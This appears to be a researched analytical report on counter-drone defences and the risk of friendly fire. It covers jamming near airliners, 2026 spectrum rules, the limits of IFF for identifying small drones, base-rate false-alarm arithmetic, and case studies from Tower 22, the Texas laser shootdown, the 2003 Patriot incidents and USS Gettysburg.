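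These accounts may be compatible. The Secret Service could have been using the equipment to guard against a real threat, or the Navy could have run the test. Larsen and Thompson asked whether it was a test, which suggests the FAA's briefings had not answered this. They also asked whether the equipment detected drones or acted against them, so it may not have been a jammer.

The case is strong evidence that counter-drone equipment can interfere with airliners even after regulators have agreed on limits, but weak evidence about automation, because none of these accounts describes the system switching itself on. Having a person approve each transmission might not have helped, because an operator watching for drones can't see a false alert in a cockpit. Filters that the operator can't bypass and a direct line to air traffic control would probably have helped more.

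### Spectrum approval in 2026

US agencies spent much of 2026 making it easier to get permission to transmit. Vincent reports that Hegseth's September 28 memorandum gave the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how military organizations request radio frequencies for counter-drone systems and recommend ways to speed up approval. The officer must also support Project Spectrum Strike, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, by making spectrum management part of the solutions it selects.

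Faster approval could be safe if engineers have already measured what a jammer does to nearby receivers and can reuse the results. It would be riskier if reviewers skipped those measurements for a base with different radio traffic. But the failure near Reagan National came after approval, so the Pentagon also needs a way to make sure crews stay within the limits.

On July 2, the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) allowed state and local law enforcement agencies to use approved counter-drone systems nationwide for 180 days, until late December. The FCC waived 18 parts of its rules "to the extent necessary," including those for aviation radio and for police and fire department radios. Agencies may use only systems on a federal list and must follow the list's operating restrictions. Any system that transmits must pass a spectrum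 evaluation before it can be listed.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes objections from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group. CTIA wants the FCC to begin with a monitored pilot program and to state that police jammers may not interfere with licensed services. It also wants agencies to notify, coordinate with or get approval from affected license holders before deploying a jammer. Finally, it wants agencies to follow "stop buzzer" rules, which require a contact who can shut off a transmission that causes interference.

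CTIA's members have their own networks to protect, but a stop buzzer would be especially useful for an automatic jammer because phone companies and air traffic controllers may notice interference before the jammer's crew does. Police must currently notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system to stop a drone. An airliner flying at 150 mph covers more than 12 miles in that time, so the notice could come too late to prevent a false alert.

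Companies that test jammers face tighter limits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the FCC requires one organization to control both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and prohibits harmful interference to anyone else. These rules protect the public, but a test on a company's own drones may show little about how the jammer would affect a busy city.

### Drones that don't depend on radio

Some drones carry a spool of fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them. The pilot's commands and the drone's video travel through the cable, so there is no radio link to detect, jam or take over. A pilot who steers by the video doesn't need satellite navigation. Russian and Ukrainian forces have used these drones widely, even though the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

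Other drones navigate by camera, comparing the view below with stored images or following a target that software has recognized. Russia deployed one, the V2U, in February 2025. Just Security says that its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself. Cameras can also take over guidance late in a flight. A person flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 most of the way, but the munition could pursue a selected target after losing its link, so jamming it during the final dive would come too late.

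Defenders therefore still need guns, interceptors, lasers or microwave weapons for the drones that jamming can't stop. They may not know in advance which drones those are, and waiting to see whether jamming works lets the drone get closer. One reasonable arrangement would be to let the jammer start automatically, because jamming is easier to reverse than gunfire, while the crew prepares a gun and decides whether to fire.

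Even this arrangement could lead to friendly fire. If the jammer cuts the link to one of the base's own drones, the drone may fly straight home. On radar, it would then look much like an attacker heading for the base.

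## Telling friendly and civilian drones from hostile ones

A returning surveillance drone, a hobbyist's quadcopter and an attack drone can look alike on radar. Crewed aircraft reduce this confusion with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a coded query and the operator's screen marks the track as friendly.

Many small drones carry no transponder. Crews on US Navy ships in the Persian Gulf had trouble telling their own Puma drones from Iranian Ababils, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Is That Our “DOT”?* In Iraq and Syria, homemade Islamic State drones looked just like the coalition's Ravens until it was too late to shoot.

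### Why IFF suits crewed aircraft better than small drones

For years, the smallest transponder certified for the military's current encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system weighed seven pounds and was about the size of a loaf of bread. A fighter jet can easily carry that, but the smallest class of military drone weighs 20 pounds or less in total.

Manufacturers have since solved much of the weight problem. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Identify Friend or Foe Transponder Receives DoD Certification* describes a 60-gram transponder that draws 3.5 watts. A Puma could easily carry it, but it would add about a quarter to the weight of a 250-gram quadcopter and use power the drone needs to stay in the air.

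Encryption is harder to shrink because it involves people as well as hardware. Some transponders need a separate encryption computer, which Unmanned Systems Technology's six-pound figure for older "mini" units excludes. A soldier also has to load the right keys before takeoff. Small drones often crash where the enemy can pick them up, and an enemy who captured a working transponder might be able to make an attack drone look friendly until the keys changed. In the Second World War, the Allies fitted explosives to their transponders so that aircrews could destroy them before a crash, but the Germans still recovered enough equipment to crack the code.

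The price of a transponder is harder to justify on a cheap drone than on a helicopter, especially if the drone explodes on its first mission. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program began with a goal of buying 30,000 small drones at an average of $5,000 each, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Seeks Solutions For $150 Million First Phase Of Drone Dominance Program*. If a transponder cost $2,000 (an assumed price), fitting one to every drone would cost $60 million and raise the price of each by 40 percent.

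Transponders also share a reply frequency, so replies from a hundred drones over one base could overlap and garble each other. The FAA bars most small civilian drones from broadcasting their position with the system airliners use, partly because it fears overloading that frequency.

### Why silence does not prove that a drone is hostile

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can positively identify friends but not enemies, according to Military Embedded Systems. A friendly drone may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, its antenna points the wrong way, or a soldier loaded expired encryption keys. A civilian drone can't answer a military code.

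Suppose 40 friendly drones fly near a base each day and their transponders fail on one flight in 20, so two of them don't reply when queried. If one enemy drone arrives the same day, two of the three drones that don't reply are friendly, even before counting civilian ones. A gun that fired at every drone that didn't reply would shoot down more friendly drones than hostile ones. A "weapons free" order would permit all three shots if the crew had no other way to identify the friendly drones.

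Transponders are still useful because they let a crew rule out the other 38 drones. Without them, the military often has to keep aircraft apart. Military Embedded Systems notes that US procedures often restrict crewed flights near drones because crews can't positively identify every aircraft.

### Other ways to identify a drone

The cheapest alternative is for units to agree with the base on when and where their drones will fly, so that the crew can treat any other drone as suspect. This works only if every unit, ally and agency reports its flights and keeps to the plan. A strong wind or a lost radio link can take a friendly drone off its route. An attacker who learns the routes can also use them, as the militias in Iraq and Syria did when they sent drones along the landing corridors.

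Many military drones already send their position to their pilots, whose control stations could pass it on to the base's command software. This adds no weight to the drone, but the two systems must be compatible and the data recent. A drone flying at 40 mph covers about 540 meters in 30 seconds, so the software could match an old report to the wrong track. Jamming can also cut off the reports just as a friendly drone starts to behave strangely.

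Civilian drones in the United States generally have to broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that gives an identification number, the drone's position, and the location of its pilot or takeoff point. Security staff can use it to find a careless hobbyist and ask them to land. But a hostile pilot can turn the broadcast off, or imitate a harmless drone because the signal isn't encrypted. Soldiers in combat can't rely on Remote ID to identify their own drones, because it would reveal the pilot's location to the enemy.

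Radio receivers can recognize the control signals of known drone models. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that these receivers can also track several drones at once and locate their operators. Knowing the model may not reveal who owns the drone, though, since Russian and Ukrainian troops fly many of the same Chinese quadcopters. Over an American town, most radio signals are lawful. When the Defense Innovation Unit sought sensors for a spring 2026 test in Arizona, it asked for ones that could work in airwaves "dominated by lawful emitters," according to Unmanned Airspace's *US defence department seeks C-UAS for Spring 2026 demonstration*. Microphones can detect a drone that sends no radio signals, but they have a short range, work poorly in background noise and need a library of known sounds.

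A camera may show a bomb or a familiar wing shape, but it needs a clear view, and the crew may have only seconds left by the time the picture is sharp. Soldiers who carry shoulder-fired missiles and have no radar link can identify aircraft only by sight. Ferguson and Lemler warned in their Modern War Institute article that this makes these soldiers more likely to hit a friendly aircraft, especially near an airfield.

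Crews can also judge a drone by how it flies. Radar shows this early, but a friendly drone returning to base flies straight at it, much as an attacker would, and an enemy scout may wander like a hobbyist's drone. Staff can learn more from flight patterns over several weeks. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Air Mobility Command wants software to help it judge whether a drone's operator is "careless, clueless, or criminal." Base Operations, the startup developing the software, compares flight patterns at different bases. Its founder, Cory Siskind, said that staff had previously plotted detections from a spreadsheet, sent them to an agency and waited two months for a slide presentation.

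Such software might show a commander that the same quadcopter appears every Saturday. It is less useful to a gun crew facing an unfamiliar drone 40 seconds away. Its categories also don't indicate whether to shoot, because a drone classed as criminal, such as a smuggler's, may pose no danger to the base.

### Why most alarms can be false even with accurate software

A hypothetical software system catches 99 percent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Whether a crew should trust its alarms depends on what share of tracked objects are hostile. The table compares a quiet period, when 2 in 1,000 are hostile, with a heavy attack, when half are.

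| | Quiet period | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 2 | 500 |
| Other tracks | 998 | 500 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | About 2 | 495 |
| Other tracks flagged by mistake | About 10 | 5 |
| Total alarms | About 12 | 500 |
| **Share of alarms that are false** | **About 83%** | **1%** |

If a gun fired automatically at every alarm in the quiet period, it would engage about five harmless objects for each hostile drone. During the heavy attack, 99 of every 100 engagements would be correct. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a commander can't judge whether automatic fire is safe from a manufacturer's claim of "99 percent accuracy".

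For only 1 percent of alarms to be false in the quiet period, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless track in 50,000. Engineers would need to run it on roughly 150,000 harmless tracks without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that it met that rate, so a demonstration with a few dozen drones is far too small to show this.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If the gun fires only when two checks, each as accurate as the software above, both flag the track, false alarms in the quiet period fall from about 100 per 10,000 tracks to one, and only about 5 percent of alarms are false. But the same problem can cause both checks to make a mistake. A friendly drone that has lost power to its radios may fail to answer IFF and also fly straight home, so both checks flag it as hostile.

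The numbers support using automatic fire during a heavy attack, but not throughout a war. The brigade in Iraq and Syria faced roughly one drone a day across its eight bases, so for most of that time a gun at any one base would have had only harmless objects to track. Leaving it on automatic all night would have exposed friendly aircraft to odds closer to those of the quiet period. It makes more sense to turn the mode on when an attack starts, or in airspace that commanders have cleared.

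Even during an attack, the share of false alarms may be higher than estimated, because friendly drones may look more like the enemy's than civilian ones do, and more of them may be in the air. If the software wrongly flagged 10 percent of the non-hostile tracks instead of 1 percent, it would produce 50 false alarms, or about 9 percent of all alarms. The percentages also give equal weight to misidentifying a $5,000 quadcopter and a helicopter full of soldiers, though a commander might accept the first risk but not the second.

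Many drone flights in the United States are harmless, or illegal but not hostile. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 meters of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Cartels use drones there to carry drugs and watch Border Patrol officers, so many of these flights were probably illegal, but few may have threatened to attack anyone. If almost none did, software that mistook 1 percent of nonhostile drones for hostile ones would raise about three false alarms every two days.

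Brigadier General Ross told police and federal officials in November 2026 that it is easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). He was talking about what equipment to buy, but the same confusion could lead a commander to overestimate how many drones are hostile.

Finding out who is flying a drone can take far longer than engaging it. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the Air Force moved F-22 fighters away before officials could establish who was responsible. In a 2026 handbook, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), the task force uses the case to argue against shooting by default.

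### What went wrong at Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22 and wounded more than 70 other people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) described preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. The Army's investigation later gave a different explanation. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the investigation's findings, though the Army had withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report.

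At 5:30 a.m., the night crew was watching a US drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept the base's powerful camera pointed at it as it came in to land. The unknown object was an attack drone, which exploded among the living quarters at 5:35.

Investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft." The soldiers said they hadn't seen the drone on their screens, and described two other objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. The friendly drone seems to have contributed to the disaster by distracting the crew, but on this evidence nobody mistook the attacking drone for an American one. The militia may also have timed its attack for the friendly drone's landing, when the base had a limited view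 of anything else.

The deaths show the danger of failing to respond, but they are weak evidence that a cautious crew held its fire for too long, because the base had only electronic defenses and no gun or missile to fire at a drone. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had turned down a request for a system that could shoot drones down. It also refused a better radar. An automatic jammer might have thrown the attacking drone off course if that drone depended on satellite navigation, but it could also have brought down the friendly drone as it landed.

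An alarm had a better chance of saving lives. The crew had about four minutes to sound one. An intelligence report had also warned, about 90 minutes before the attack, that militias were discussing one. But nobody told the base to take cover. The soldiers were unsure who was responsible for what, and an enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer. Investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions."

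Software could have sounded the alarm for any unidentified track heading toward the base. But the radars at Tower 22 didn't classify objects, so flocks of birds might have set off the alarm night after night until soldiers stopped running to the bunkers. Better classification would have helped even at a base with no weapons to shoot down drones. After the attack, the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders to the base and increased training.

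### The government drone shot down in Texas

On February 25, 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a small US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, a Texas border town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. US officials confirmed this to The War Zone (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). Reuters (2026) gives the same date, but Funk and Toropin date the incident to February 26, when the agencies issued a joint statement about it.

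In that statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA acknowledged only that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. Senator Maria Cantwell gave stronger confirmation in a letter after a classified briefing for senators on March 4. In the letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Federal Agencies Immediately Address Coordination Failures, Aviation Safety Risks* (2026), she wrote that CBP had failed to tell the military about its drone flights. People familiar with the incident told Insurance Journal (2026) that the military didn't realize CBP was flying the drone.

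Flight restrictions already covered the area around Fort Hancock. Closing airspace usually makes identification easier because fewer harmless aircraft should be there. But it can make identification harder when a friendly agency flies in unannounced, because the crew has a reason to treat any unexpected drone as hostile. Similarly, the commander in the base-rate example may believe that most tracks in a closed area are hostile, but that is true only if everyone else stays out or reports their flights.

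None of these accounts describes the laser as firing automatically or identifies who approved the shot. If a person approved it, that safeguard failed because the person didn't know the drone belonged to CBP. An automatic laser with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. In either case, a phone call from CBP or a live feed of its drones' positions could have prevented it.

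Two weeks earlier, CBP had fired a borrowed military laser at what later reports identified as Mylar balloons, and the incident led to the closure of El Paso's airspace. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, joined Cantwell, a Democrat, in criticizing the agencies after the March briefing. He said that "coordination fell far below what should have happened," according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026).

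The mistake in Jordan was far worse than the one in Texas, because three people died rather than the government losing a small drone. That doesn't mean crews should always shoot when in doubt, since the next unannounced aircraft could have people in it. Waiting is also usually less risky at the Texas border than it was at Tower 22, where an unknown object was much more likely to be a weapon because militias had spent months attacking US bases nearby.

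The military has kept using lasers at the border. In September 2026, officials said one had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). That count shows that the laser works, but it doesn't measure how reliably its crews identify their targets.

### Efforts to identify friendly drones in 2025 and 2026

The Army's largest recent purchase in this area is a new IFF transponder for its own aircraft. In April 2026, it awarded Sagetech Avionics a ten-year contract for the transponder worth up to $248.5 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026). The transponder sends an aircraft's encrypted position and speed to other friendly aircraft. Fitting it to helicopters could help prevent a counter-drone crew's worst mistakes, such as shooting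 one down, if the crew's equipment can read the signal, but it won't identify an infantry squad's quadcopter.

In a request for information, Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota seeks ground-based drone sensors that work with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, detect hovering drones, and can estimate an object's length, now or in the future. An accurate length would help distinguish a small quadcopter from a Shahed, but not a friendly quadcopter from a hostile one of the same model.

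The clearest public test result dates from November 2019, when Pierce Aerospace put a Bluetooth beacon on a friendly drone at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and flew it among several "enemy" drones. Soldiers in an armored vehicle shot down enemy drones and spared the friendly one, the company's chief executive told Defense One (*When Both Sides Have Drones, How Do You Know Which Ones to Kill?*, 2020). The test showed that a cheap beacon can work with a counter-drone weapon, but it involved only one friendly drone, and the account comes from the company selling the beacon. An enemy could also jam a Bluetooth signal, or copy it if the beacon had no secure code.

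Flytrap 5.0, a month-long exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026, created more realistic conditions. A US company of about 150 soldiers fought British paratroopers in unscripted mock battles. Both sides tested jamming, and soldiers massed drones to overload the defenses. The exercise was well suited to measuring how often soldiers mistake their own drones for the enemy's. When reporters asked how many drones the troops had shot down, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck said his team was still collecting the data (Wright, 2026, *FlyTrap 5.0*). To be useful, the results would also need to include how many friendly drones each side shot down or jammed by mistake.

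In its handbook, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 describes AI as a way to sort sensor data and flag anything unusual, but it wants people to decide what to engage. It also calls for rehearsed procedures for when identification is incomplete. The handbook is guidance and doesn't change what Pentagon policy permits. Its advice suits the base-rate problem because flags can help a person decide where to look even if most of them are wrong.

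Base Operations is working on the slower task of recognizing patterns. The Air Force expanded its contract by up to $2 million in late 2026, to run through early 2028. Siskind told Vincent that users wished they'd had the prototype on their last deployment. That suggests demand for the software but doesn't show how often it classifies a drone correctly.

Federal agencies also signed a memorandum in November 2026 on their counter-drone roles and how they review the safety of new equipment. The government hasn't released the text. Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, described a process for assessing counter-drone technology and an eventual list of approved systems. Such reviews could determine whether a laser is safe to use near airliners. To prevent another shootdown like the one at Fort Hancock, agencies would also have to tell each other when and where they are flying their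 own drones.

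## Friendly-fire shootdowns from Patriot in 2003 to the Red Sea and after

Air defense crews have mistaken crewed aircraft for enemy weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in the Red Sea after hours of drone and missile attacks. The US and British governments have published far more about these cases than about any mistaken shot by a counter-drone weapon.

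### How Patriot's automatic mode works

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the Army fielded in the 1980s against aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify the objects its radar tracks and display them as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded identification friend or foe (IFF) queries to aircraft.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

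Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle," meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each engagement.

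Hawley thinks the Army trusted the mode too much after that war. The software had already failed in the opposite way, by letting a missile through. The Register (2004) quotes a congressional watchdog's finding that a software problem made a battery at Dhahran miss a Scud that killed 28 Americans.

### The British Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003 (GMT), a Tornado jet returning from Iraq was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The system sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense and killed both airmen aboard the jet.

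The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began to descend. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

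Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before takeoff, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

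The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through another battery. The board concluded that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

The board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may have started counting at different points, but the board's figure deserves more weight because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, and a crew with a minute could have waited for that.

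It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The ministry says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person decided to fire.

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's board blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. British investigators accepted that the crew had complied with the rules but thought the rules were inadequate. Five of the eight contributory factors they listed concerned how the US Army had programmed, connected or operated Patriot.

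### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On March 24, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the incident as a US aircraft firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system." Two days earlier, a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado because the crew feared an anti-radiation missile.

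Automation may have contributed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, an expert said the Pentagon would examine Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar may lock on to a target without an operator's intervention. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but it gives no source. The case is therefore much better evidence about the pilot's mistake than about the battery's mode.

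### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. Hawley says they had crews put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post, intending only to prepare to fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and hit it. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

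In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and White was flying near where the computer predicted the target would be. Hawley's earlier report and the Defense Science Board instead describe the system as misclassifying the jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's findings that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, and its summary did not explain the misidentification.

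These versions point to different remedies. A working IFF system might stop a computer from classifying a jet as a missile, but a false track has no transponder to answer a query. Other reporting makes false tracks plausible. The Register carried an embedded reporter's account of false tracks on Patriot screens during the war, and Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems with the upgraded system had contributed to White's death.

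An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and he doubted they knew they had engaged a jet. The director could have intervened, but only after realizing that the order had launched a missile.

Commanders had added the standby step as a safeguard, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so taking a launcher out of standby caused it to fire. Separate controls for preparing a launcher and permitting it to fire would have prevented this, as would a warning that automatic mode was still on.

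### What the Defense Science Board found

The board considered Patriot a "substantial success" against ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Two of the 11 US engagements in the war, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

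Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. This rate looks very different from the previous figure, but both are correct because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A similar imbalance can make most drone alarms false when few hostile drones are flying.

The board found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense units also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone." Finally, the Army had set up Patriot to operate largely automatically and had trained its operators to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

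The board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, but militias in Iraq and Syria later sent drones along such routes.

### Why a supervising operator may not step in

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Operators with this bias monitor the system poorly and accept its recommendations without thinking. Relying on a machine is often reasonable, and Patriot correctly identified nine real missiles, but reliance becomes a problem when operators stop checking for errors.

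Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching for rare events, and those who have only been monitoring a system are slower to notice a problem and take over. Before taking over, they have to work out what the computer is doing and why. If that takes most of the minute, they have little time left to check whether the target is friendly.

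Rare alerts also give operators little chance to learn when to doubt the system. If 99 out of 100 alerts are correct and a crew gets one a month, a crew that always agrees with the system could go more than eight years before making a mistake. Each correct alert would strengthen the habit of agreeing.

The Army's training made this worse. Hawley found a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, and the Army's own board criticized "rote drills." Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied."

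Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he had some stake in this explanation. He also relied on interviews, inquiry documents and observations of training, which can't show how much each factor contributed. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized training that encouraged crews to trust the system, which makes his account more convincing.

He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if Pentagon policy would class it as operator-supervised.

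### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no deaths, but it would have been far more dangerous earlier in the war.

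Later, the Army added more oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also tested a Fire Coordination Center, which would move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion's command post. In a trial of the center and new software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent," according to Hawley's 2007 report. The crews had not received enough training, so it is hard to judge the new equipment by the result.

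In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that soldiers still left these jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar mistakes still appeared in software tests, especially when events departed from the script. His account may not describe today's crews. Hawley doesn't oppose automation and warns that operators who trust it too little could fail to cope with a large ballistic missile attack.

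### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

USS Gettysburg coordinated air and missile defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The group struck Houthi targets in Yemen on December 21, 2024, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

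The Navy reassigned some of the strike jets to help stop them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators the change surprised him. Shukla's analysis of the redacted Navy investigation, *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), reports that his crew had only a couple of slides from the mission briefing, with no plan for the defensive fighters, to help them follow the change.

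The equipment was also failing. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT. The ship's IFF system had averaged 11 faults a day over the previous week and failed five more times in the last five hours. The crew reset it each time but didn't report the failures up the chain of command. As the last jets returned, a new shift took over in the ship's combat center without knowing about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

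A helicopter landing also limited the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar plane overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar had problems.

At 11:23 p.m. GMT, the crew detected two Super Hornets on their way to land on the Truman. The ship's system had tagged the jets as "unknown." People aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The captain and two senior watch officers took part in the decision, and the ship fired an SM-2 missile in self-defense. Shukla puts the launch at 11:24 and Air Force Times at 11:25, so the crew had roughly one to two minutes between detection and launch.

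The leading jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, slower and higher than a typical sea-skimming missile. It had already checked in with the carrier for landing. Its two aviators saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone or missile, until the SM-2 turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered them.

About 40 seconds after the first launch, the ship fired at the second jet, which was five nautical miles behind. The pilot lit the afterburners and maneuvered, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Nobody had warned the pilots of the helicopter approaching the cruiser's deck. The first launch overwhelmed their night-vision goggles, and the helicopter was still close by during the second.

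Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order would have had to reach the ship within about 40 seconds to prevent the second launch. As with Patriot, the weapon fired again before the people who could intervene understood the mistake.

Navy investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup," meaning that crew members did not challenge the error strongly enough. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

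A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software across the fleet and was "not just a cruiser issue." The Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct flaws in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Better software should help, but the crew made the failure worse by assuming that Link 16 and IFF worked. An aircraft that IFF doesn't identify looks more suspicious to people who believe the system is working.

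The published accounts don't include the Aegis setting the ship was using. The investigators attributed each launch to human decisions, so requiring a person's approval would not have protected the jets.

### US jets lost to Kuwaiti fire

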